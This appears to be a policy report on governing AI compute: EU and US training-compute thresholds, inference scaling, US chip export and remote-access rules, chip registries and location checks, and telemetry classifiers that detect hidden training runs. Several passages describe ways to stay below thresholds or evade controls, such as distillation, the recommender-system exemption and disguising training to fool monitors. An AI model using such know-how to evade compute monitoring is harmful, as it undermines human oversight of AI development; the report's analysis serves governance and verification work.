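| Updating the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training older weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
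| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns (distillation) | No |
| Training a separate model that scores the new model's outputs | No |

The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning. Generating the attempts contributes to the model's capabilities, so it should count under the general rule. The treatment of synthetic data supports this reading, because a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the computation for all 100. The rule for the scoring model is less clear, because the annex excludes the computation for training it but doesn't mention the computation for running it.

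Some exclusions let a developer lower its total. It could publish its synthetic data, although its rivals could then train on the data too. It could also train a large model, then train a smaller one on the large model's answers. The smaller model's total would include the computation used to generate those answers, if they stayed private, but not the computation used to train the large model.

The counting rule can matter more than the choice of hardware. If a model with N parameters generates 100 attempts of equal length and trains on ten of them, the usual rules of thumb give these figures for each token in an attempt's length:

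- generating the attempts takes 100 × 2 × N, or 200 × N FLOP
- training on the best ten takes 10 × 6 × N, or 60 × N FLOP

Inference makes up 77% of the 260 × N total. A developer that counted only updates to the weights would report less than a quarter of the computation that the Commission wants to know about. If the model trained on every attempt, inference would make up only 25%.

Converting chip-hours into FLOP also becomes harder. Suppose the chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training but only 10% when generating text, where memory bandwidth limits them. In the first example, generation would then take 93% of the chip-hours. An inspector who assumed 40% utilisation throughout would get 3.3 times the true total, and one who counted only the hours labelled "training" would get less than a quarter of it. Both errors are much larger than the 30% that the Commission allows.

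The purpose of a chip-hour can even change after the hour is over. A server might answer a customer in May, and the developer might train on that answer in June. The annex doesn't discuss this case. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers mark customer inference that later feeds into training, which would at least allow those chip-hours to be moved into the right category.

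### More ability from the same training

Letting a model reason for longer, or choosing among many of its attempts, can also improve its performance without changing its weights. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern already found in experiments, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds roughly the same amount to accuracy.

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that using more compute for inference could undermine training thresholds altogether. Earlier research suggested that a tenfold increase in inference often improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. Taking a value within that range, Ord calculates that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, or with 10²⁶ at the low end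 of the range. Its training compute would still be below every threshold in force.

When a training run ends, a developer could use the same chips to give many people quick answers or a few people much better ones, and the model's training compute total would be the same either way. A 1,000-token exchange with a model of 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An exchange that uses 10,000 times as much compute takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or five and a half hours on one chip of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 10% utilisation. A cluster of 10,000 such chips could handle 18 million of the smaller exchanges an hour or 1,800 of the larger ones.

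Ord concedes that many methods reach a plateau, after which extra inference brings no improvement. Giving a model of GPT-4's generation 100,000 times its usual computation might waste most of it. Getting past a plateau takes research, though developers were making quick progress. OpenAI's o3, for example, made use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as some mathematics and programming. A model could therefore be far better at finding software flaws than expected from its training compute, but only about as good as expected at other work.

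Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticises thresholds more broadly. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training*, she argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable, and that more computation doesn't always mean more risk. If so, a fixed threshold is a poor guide to risk even if everyone counts computation correctly.

Results from 2026 support part of this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of general ability, while their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, barely changed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on pretraining alone would have put the weaker model in the stricter category. The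 EU and Californian totals include reinforcement learning, so they would reflect some of the extra work on o3, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which includes the record of pretraining loss for the company's models. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, added that many used much less.

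backslashN (2026) reports a clarification, in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, that the figures include reinforcement learning. A different way of counting post-training therefore doesn't explain the low totals.

Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than larger runs have. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) also reports the claim that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single model. Computing power would remain perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a great deal of it. A company could therefore use very large clusters to improve its models without any single model crossing the American threshold.

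Anthropic may still fall under both American laws, because "most" allows for some models above the 10²⁶ threshold, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer in New York. But the models below that threshold would not legally be frontier models, however capable they were. The disclosure also does not show how many of them fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Ord's argument began from reports that pre-training had almost stopped producing gains, but that premise has not held up. The loss of Anthropic's models barely changed between mid-2024 and early 2025, then fell from 0.279 to 0.237 by the release of Fable 5.2 in late 2026. Training thresholds now have two separate problems, because inference adds ability after training and training achieves more with each FLOP.

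More efficient training also lets old hardware train more capable models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, training that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ FLOP after 1.3 to 3.3 years. A cluster of 10,000 A100s would take two and a half years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP and 93 days to perform 10²⁵. Chips no longer used for frontier training could therefore be used to train models that match earlier frontier models while staying below the American thresholds.

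People disagree about how much this weakens plans to monitor large clusters. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computation. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods might cut this to a third. The remaining 10²⁶ FLOP would still take about 290 days on 10,000 chips as fast as the H100. A secret project of that size is possible but would need a substantial site for that long.

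### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. Ord cites their work for the point that a threshold singles out the few models that might be dangerous and leaves the great majority alone. The filter only has to identify which models deserve a closer look, and evaluations can then establish what those models can do.

This defence answers a good part of Hooker's criticism. A weak connection between compute and risk is tolerable if crossing the threshold leads only to further examination. Developers can also estimate training compute from the planned parameters and tokens before training starts, whereas tests of a finished model have to wait until training is over.

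A threshold does most harm when it misses a dangerous model, because nobody then examines that model further. Ansari's *Beyond Training* describes work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more inference. The EU total covers much of the first three, because a provider has to count the computation used to train any weights it starts from. A gap remains where one company modifies another's model. The modifier becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The total does not include extra inference at deployment.

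Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. Frontier training runs have grown quickly, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Anthropic wants a lower threshold in the United States. 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory rules for leading developers, identified by training computation above 10²⁵ FLOP, AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion.

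The lower threshold seems better for a first filter, provided that developers of harmless models can leave the category quickly. It would bring in more models for review, but the EU already has a procedure for contesting the classification. A higher threshold would save work but would leave out models like most of those Anthropic released in 2026.

Tests based on money avoid the problem of counting chip-hours but have their own faults. New York's original law classed developers as large if they had spent more than $5 million on computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amount of computation that meets such a test changes with chip prices. The 69 million chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost more than $550 million at H100 rental prices in summer 2023 and about $118 million in October 2025. The revenue test that replaced it is steadier, but it misses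 a well-funded company with a large cluster and few customers. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Governing inference as well

Ord objects to the obvious fix of adding inference to the total, because the total would then depend on how somebody uses a model, whereas present thresholds regulate the model itself as a dangerous object. With the 100-billion-parameter model, either 50 billion ordinary exchanges or five million deep ones would use 10²⁵ FLOP. A popular homework helper could therefore cross the threshold while a small group asking a few thousand very hard questions stayed far below it.

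A limit on each task would track the risk more closely. But to enforce it, the provider would have to recognise which requests belong to the same task, and a user could spread them over several accounts. As a compromise, Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. Reasoning models are now so common that the lower threshold might apply to nearly everyone.

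Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that commercial technology for fifteen of them is already in use. This is encouraging for rules aimed at cooperative companies, but the ratings don't measure whether the technology would satisfy a regulator. None of the twenty would be adequate against a state running its own models. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run does.

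Ansari calls existing thresholds "silent" on inference. That is right for inference that serves customers, but too strong overall, because the EU guidelines count every forward pass used to generate private synthetic data as training compute.

Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be harder to align with human intentions. Chips would move from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and models would keep improving. Kaplan proposes relying more on the abilities of finished models, alongside measures such as how much AI contributes to its own development. Testing abilities directly avoids the problem because it doesn't matter how the developer used its chips, but it can't be done until there is a model to test.

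Companies could instead publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes this among three measurements for public reporting. In a fuller system described by Dean and Larsen, a company would record the chip-hours, chip type, model and data for every job, and for inference, whether the output feeds into training. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them against the records.

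This would provide the record of chip-hours by use that a training threshold needs, and would keep doing so when the hardware changed jobs. It is weakest when a company runs work on somebody else's chips or puts research in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. On the cluster of 100,000 chips, 6% of a year's computation at 40% utilisation is 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An audit that accurate could confirm that a company had moved half its chips from research to serving customers, but it couldn't rule out a hidden training run at seven times the EU threshold.

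## Can export and cloud rules tell one use of a chip from another?

Export controls apply before anyone trains a model, when a company ships a chip or, since November 2026, rents one out. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which AI chips need an export licence. It set its first limits, based on what a chip can do, in October 2022 and revised them a year later. Some newer rules depend instead on who is using the chip, and a few depend on what it is used for.

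### How US rules score a chip

The October 2023 rule uses two measures:

- total processing performance (TPP) = peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, × the length of the numbers in bits
- performance density = TPP / the area of the chip's silicon, in square millimetres

The speed excludes sparsity, and the number format that gives the highest result counts. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Its 8-bit speed gives almost the same result (1,979 × 8 = 15,832), because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. An H20's TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Both chips have about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so the H100's density is 19.4 and the H20's is 2.9.

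A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets both conditions in any row of this table:

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 or more | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold in the first row. The H20 narrowly misses the second row because its TPP is 32 points too low, and the third because its density is 0.3 too low.

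Without the density limit, a buyer could match a large chip by combining many small ones, each with a low TPP. The limit also makes compliant chips expensive to design. Nvidia kept the H20's density down by using as much silicon as in an H100 and leaving many of the circuits switched off.

### What the score misses

TPP is a reasonable guide to how fast a chip can train a model, but a poor one to how fast it can generate answers. In the earlier decode example, with 32 requests per batch, memory bandwidth limits the H20 to 128 TFLOP/s, which corresponds to a TPP of 2,048, so any further arithmetic speed would go unused. A designer can therefore keep a chip's TPP below 2,400, as Nvidia did with the H20, without slowing this job.

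An H20 has eight times as much memory bandwidth per point of TPP as an H100. A regulator who adds up the TPP of all the chips in a country could estimate how much training those chips can do, but might badly misjudge how many users they can serve.

Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if its speed times bit length was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 GB a second. The A100 met both conditions, with 4,992 and 600 GB a second. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 GB a second, and later the H800, a version of the H100 that also had slower links.

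Slower links should hold back large training runs more than inference, so this limit targeted a relevant feature. But DeepSeek was still able to train V3 on H800s with links of 400 GB a second. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on links, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls for their arithmetic speed alone. Nvidia designed the H20 in response.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in most accelerators. The controls covered stacks sold separately, which Chinese chip makers needed for their own accelerators, but not memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could go on selling the H20.

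### Licences for the H20 and H200

The legal status of the same chip, Nvidia's H20, changed twice in about four months in 2025. In April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

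Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the faster H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25%. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the bureau has considered applications for such chips case by case since 15 January 2026. Previously, its default had been to refuse them. Exporters must certify that there is enough supply for US customers, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and meet conditions on customer checks and remote access.

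To qualify for this treatment, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second. The policy limits bandwidth, the feature that matters most for decode, but sets the limit well above what the H200 offers.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the policy change reduces the performance gap created by the controls from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Dividing a TPP of about 56,000, roughly that of Nvidia's B300, by the TPPs of the H20 and H200 gives the same ratios. The gap in memory bandwidth was already much smaller. The B300's 8 TB/s is twice the H20's and 1.67 times the H200's. Allowing the H200 therefore makes a large difference to training in China and a small one to decode.

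### Gaming cards

Under the October 2023 rule, a chip that its maker did not design or market for data centres needs a licence only if its TPP is at least 4,800. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4080 gaming card has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8.2. It is exempt as a gaming card, but the same chip would need a licence if Nvidia sold it for data centres.

The more powerful RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, which exceeds the limit even for a gaming card. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with fewer working cores and a TPP of about 4,700. The L20, Nvidia's data-centre card with the same silicon, has a TPP of only about 1,900. The rules thus allowed Chinese gamers to buy a card with about two and a half times the arithmetic speed of the L20.

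It is reasonable to treat gaming cards more lightly because many people buy them for games, and their small memories and slow links make them poorly suited to frontier training. But a buyer can still put them in a server. Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card software has forbidden use in data centres, except for blockchain processing, but a contract term does not physically prevent that use.

Researchers have found several ways to use these cards for AI. In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues presented Petals, a system that ran a 176-billion-parameter model on consumer cards connected over the internet, at about one token a second. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues presented GaLore, a method that reduces the memory needed for training, and showed that a single 24 GB card could hold everything needed to pre-train a 7-billion-parameter model. But training such a model on 140 billion tokens would take one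 RTX 4090 well over a year.

Running finished models is a more realistic use of gaming cards than training frontier ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming card caught up with the best models of any size within about a year. A rule that exempts gaming cards is therefore easier to defend as a way to slow frontier training than as a way to limit access to capable models.

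Chip factories can't always rely on what a designer says a chip is for. A separate US rule requires them to presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres and need a licence. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

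### Rules about the customer and the work

Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips to a business whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, even if the business itself is elsewhere. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. It also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

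In 2009 and 2014 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken the position that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence to receive an H100, but could rent thousands from a local data centre. In August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

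#### The May 2025 policy on training

The bureau first tried to restrict some of this work by its purpose. In a policy statement of May 2025, it warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use advanced chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also applied to chips a cloud company already had, if it began using them for such training.

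In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts doesn't excuse a company. The policy is still hard for a cloud company to follow, because the company has to know whether its customer is training a model or only running one, and what somebody will do with a model that may not exist yet. A customer's home country and the size of its order might raise suspicion, but neither would be enough to answer these questions.

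The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would also have taken into account where the finished model was going. In some cases, cloud companies would have been expected to ask whether a customer intended to export its model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

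#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will give companies from China or the other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. A data centre that later starts providing that much access also needs a licence. Those that already provided it when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

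The threshold equals about 758 H100s, 2,400 A100s or 214 B300s. In 16-bit arithmetic it is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order. At 40% utilisation, a site of this size would take 386 days to reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It could do much more if used for inference, since 758 H100s in the earlier decode example could generate up to 118 billion tokens a day with a 30-billion-parameter model.

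The AI Diffusion Rule had treated much larger amounts as low-risk for some buyers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Chinese companies could not use that exception, so a shipment's treatment depended on the customer's nationality as well as the amount of hardware.

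Because TPP measures speed, the threshold doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year uses 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, while one that rents 7,000 for a day uses 168,000 chip-hours and exceeds it.

A data centre full of H20s could serve many users, but it would also seem to fall outside the rule unless the bureau has classified the chip differently. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule covers chips in the bureau's main categories for advanced computing, and the H20's scores are too low for the October 2023 definition of those categories.

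The rule also counts data centres together if their operator runs them as a single system. This provision suits training better than inference, which can run at separate sites that aren't linked.

Unlike the May 2025 policy, the new rule doesn't distinguish between training and inference. In its summary, the bureau says the aim is to stop Chinese companies from using US chips to train advanced models, but the background section also mentions running them. Switching between the two makes no difference for a site that serves a Chinese company. A change of customer does matter, and the rule covers it even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original export.

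One exemption does depend on the kind of work. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see, do not need a licence because the bureau considers them less of a threat. An operator relying on this exemption has to know what its customer is running.

| Rule | What the operator has to know about the customer | What it has to know about the work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports, since November 2023 | Headquarters and ultimate parent company | Nothing under this requirement |
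| Policy on training, May 2025 | Headquarters, and any link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | Whether it is training, and what the model is for |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Headquarters and ultimate parent company, including indirect customers | How much computing power it involves, and whether it is a recommender system if the operator claims the exemption |

The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will end up with restricted buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

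Banks have begun to check customers as well. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Lenders are cautious partly because the rule presumes a supplier knows about a forbidden use if a foreign data centre can't or won't disclose its ownership. A lender can ask who rents the servers and make the answer a condition of the loan, but it can't see what the servers are running any better than the operator can.

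### Who holds a chip after its first sale?

A seller may know a chip's first buyer well but not know where the chip is five years later, when it may have passed through several owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*, guidance written for the AI Diffusion Rule, acknowledges that different companies may own a data centre, own its chips, guard the building, protect the computer systems and use the computing power. A sales record identifies at most one or two of these companies.

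Repairs add to the uncertainty. When a chip fails, a technician may send it to the manufacturer and install a replacement with a different serial number. At the replacement rate for H100s in the Delta computing system (0.82% a year), a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 820 a year, more than enough to exceed the threshold for remote access. Some of the removed chips will be scrap, but others will work again after repair, so a record of who holds which chips has to include them too.

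The bureau's May 2026 guidance does not require "bona fide" data-centre operators to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips they already have, according to Holland & Knight (2026). But it doesn't define "bona fide", and the permission lasts only until further notice.

#### Registries

A chip registry would give each chip an identity and require owners to report every sale, repair and disposal. Inspectors could then check a random sample. Suppose an owner has registered 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only ten are missing, the inspector has to ask for about 2,600 chips to have the same chance.

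A registry could detect when large numbers of chips go missing, at a modest cost, if inspectors can visit the sites and the chips' identities are hard to copy. It would work best for new chips in big data centres. Adding chips that have already changed owners would depend on the current owners reporting them, and small resellers would find the paperwork harder than cloud companies would.

A registry also records a chip's holder, which is often not the company using it. Under the remote-access rule, a registered chip can stay in the same rack with the same owner and still need a new licence because a different customer has rented it. To be of any help, the registry would have to include large rentals, and its entries would then change much more often.

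#### Location checks

A trusted server can help to verify a chip's location by timing the chip's reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message from a server in Singapore and the chip's reply take no more than 5 milliseconds in total, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. It could be in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, but not in one in China. Network delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is.

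The check relies on a secret key that identifies the chip and can't be copied to another machine, and on trusted servers fairly close to the data centres. A failed check may only mean that the network was slow or the chip was switched off, so it is better used as a reason to inspect than as proof of a violation.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could report where its chips were. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported chips. Such measures may put off buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged risk that its H20 chip contained tracking features and hidden controls. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

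Location checks would help enforce controls on where chips go, but they would do little to enforce the remote-access rule, because a Chinese company can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia.

#### Duties on resale

A rule can require each seller to check the next buyer. US controls already apply to later exports and to some transfers within a foreign country, and the November rule extends them to a change of use. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule covers foreign-made equipment that contains any controlled US content, however little.

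These duties take little work when a cloud company sells thousands of chips to one buyer. They work less well as the chips are resold to more buyers, because every seller has to check its buyer properly and one careless sale can leave the record incomplete. A duty to report sales to a registry would at least let a regulator see where the record stopped.

### Capability or use?

The best argument for controlling chips by capability is that an exporter can calculate a chip's score from its specifications before shipping it, without predicting how the buyer will use it. The score stays the same if the use changes, so a limit on total processing performance (TPP) applies to an H100 whether it trains a frontier model or analyses medical scans.

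The main objection to such a limit is that it blocks a great deal of harmless work. Designers can also weaken the feature that a rule measures and keep the others, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20, and buyers may be able to make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

Rules about use are more precise in principle, because they don't restrict the medical scans. In practice, suppliers need information that customers control and can change overnight. The May 2025 policy is a weak way to decide in advance who may rent chips, and would be most useful after the event, against a company that clearly knew it was helping a military project.

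The November 2026 rule is based mainly on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. A cloud company already needs to know whom to bill and how many chips to provide, and a customer's parent company changes less often than its workload. Ownership can still be hard to trace, and a customer may divide its work among several cloud companies. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold. This would distinguish a day's rental from a year's, but a provider still couldn't see what the customer rented elsewhere.

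For cloud services, the most workable controls seem to be those based on who the customer is and how much computing they use. For chip sales, they seem to be those based on what the chip can do, especially if they cover memory bandwidth and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The drawback is that a Chinese hospital faces the same test as a military contractor until somebody reviews its licence application.

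The exemption for recommender systems is the part of the November rule most vulnerable to chip reuse. A social media company could rent thousands of accelerators to recommend videos and train a language model on them at night. The exemption would be safer if it applied only where the cloud company runs the recommender software itself. If customers can install any software, the cloud company has to take their word for what the chips are doing or find a way to tell from outside.

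## Can a monitor tell what a chip is being used for?

Cloud companies already know a lot about how customers use their chips, because they need the information for billing and repairs. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of these companies and read the privacy policies of several large and small ones to find out what they record.

| Type of record | Examples | Do cloud companies collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
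|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, model settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

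Billing records alone can settle the easy cases, because they show the most computation a customer could have done. A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days could not have reached the EU's threshold on those chips, even at their peak speed.

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies protect models and data centres against theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and enforce the rules by cutting off access. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments when they check identities and turn customers away. For a large cluster, the cloud company would ask the customer what it planned to run, compare the answer with technical data from the machines, and investigate unclear cases.

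The proposal also covers companies that run their own models in their own data centres, as Google does. But such a company would be checking itself, so a regulator would have more reason to want evidence from other sources.

### Why training leaves physical traces

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference because of the backward pass, so it also uses roughly three times as much energy for the same text. A chip has a maximum power draw, so much of the extra work takes more time, and a training chip doesn't necessarily draw three times the power.

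The timing of a chip's activity is a better clue. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update at the end of each training step stands out most. Memory bandwidth probably limits the speed of this update, so the chip's electrical activity drops until the next step begins. When many chips train together, combining their gradients also produces bursts of traffic that are much more regular than users' requests.

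A monitor has to follow a chip over time to tell whether it is training a model, because a single measurement of how hard the chip is working is not enough. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, tested 286 ways of running models without training them on an H100. In 35% of them, arithmetic intensity (FLOP per byte moved) was within the range for training. Prefill, the stage when a model processes its prompt, was almost identical to training in some cases.

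### Nine signals, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari's monitor uses nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates of data transfer to and from the host computer. The readings contain no code, data or model weights. Taking them once a second doesn't measurably slow the work, whereas a more detailed tool that other researchers used makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

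The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200. They report 162 different workloads in the text, but their table adds up to 149. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Some of the language models they trained had 70 billion parameters. The runs took only about 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of five minutes of chip time each.

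The monitor divides the readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long. For each window it calculates 166 quantities, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, in this case a collection of 400 decision trees, then labels the window. Each tree reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no tests on the quantities, and the forest uses the most common label. In the version meant for practical use, one forest separates AI from other work and a second separates training from inference.

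The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly in runs it had not learned from. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. The researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives both 99.4% and 99.8%. But classifiers trained on a single gaming GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would need training examples from several kinds of hardware, but one classifier might then cover both a new B200 and an old A100.

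The largest test used eight GPUs in one machine, whereas frontier training uses thousands of chips across many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain easy to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much. That is plausible, but nobody has tested this classifier at that scale. The tests also left out chips from companies other than Nvidia and servers that handle many users at once, which is the main work of a commercial inference cluster.

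Accuracy falls when somebody deliberately disguises training, to between 43% and 87% for the hardest kinds that the classifier had not learned from.

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them before they leave the machine and keeps anyone from replacing the monitoring program. A cloud company monitoring its customers is in a better position than a regulator monitoring the cloud company, because the cloud company controls the computer that takes the readings.

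### How many alarms would be right?

A classifier with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are training, and the classifier's error rates apply to whole jobs. The classifier would catch 98.9% of the training runs, or about 20. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 980 jobs, or about 30, so only about 20 of the 50 alarms would be correct.

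| Training runs among 1,000 jobs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of the windows labelled as training were training. That figure is close to the last row because well over half of their runs were training. It would be much lower in a cluster that mostly serves users.

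The error rates are for 30-second windows, and a job that lasts a day contains 2,880 of them. At 3.06%, a harmless job would set off about 88 false alarms a day. If the errors were scattered at random, the monitor could avoid most false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. But some harmless jobs may resemble training the whole time, and waiting wouldn't help with those. So the number of false alarms per job could be much lower than in the table or about the same.

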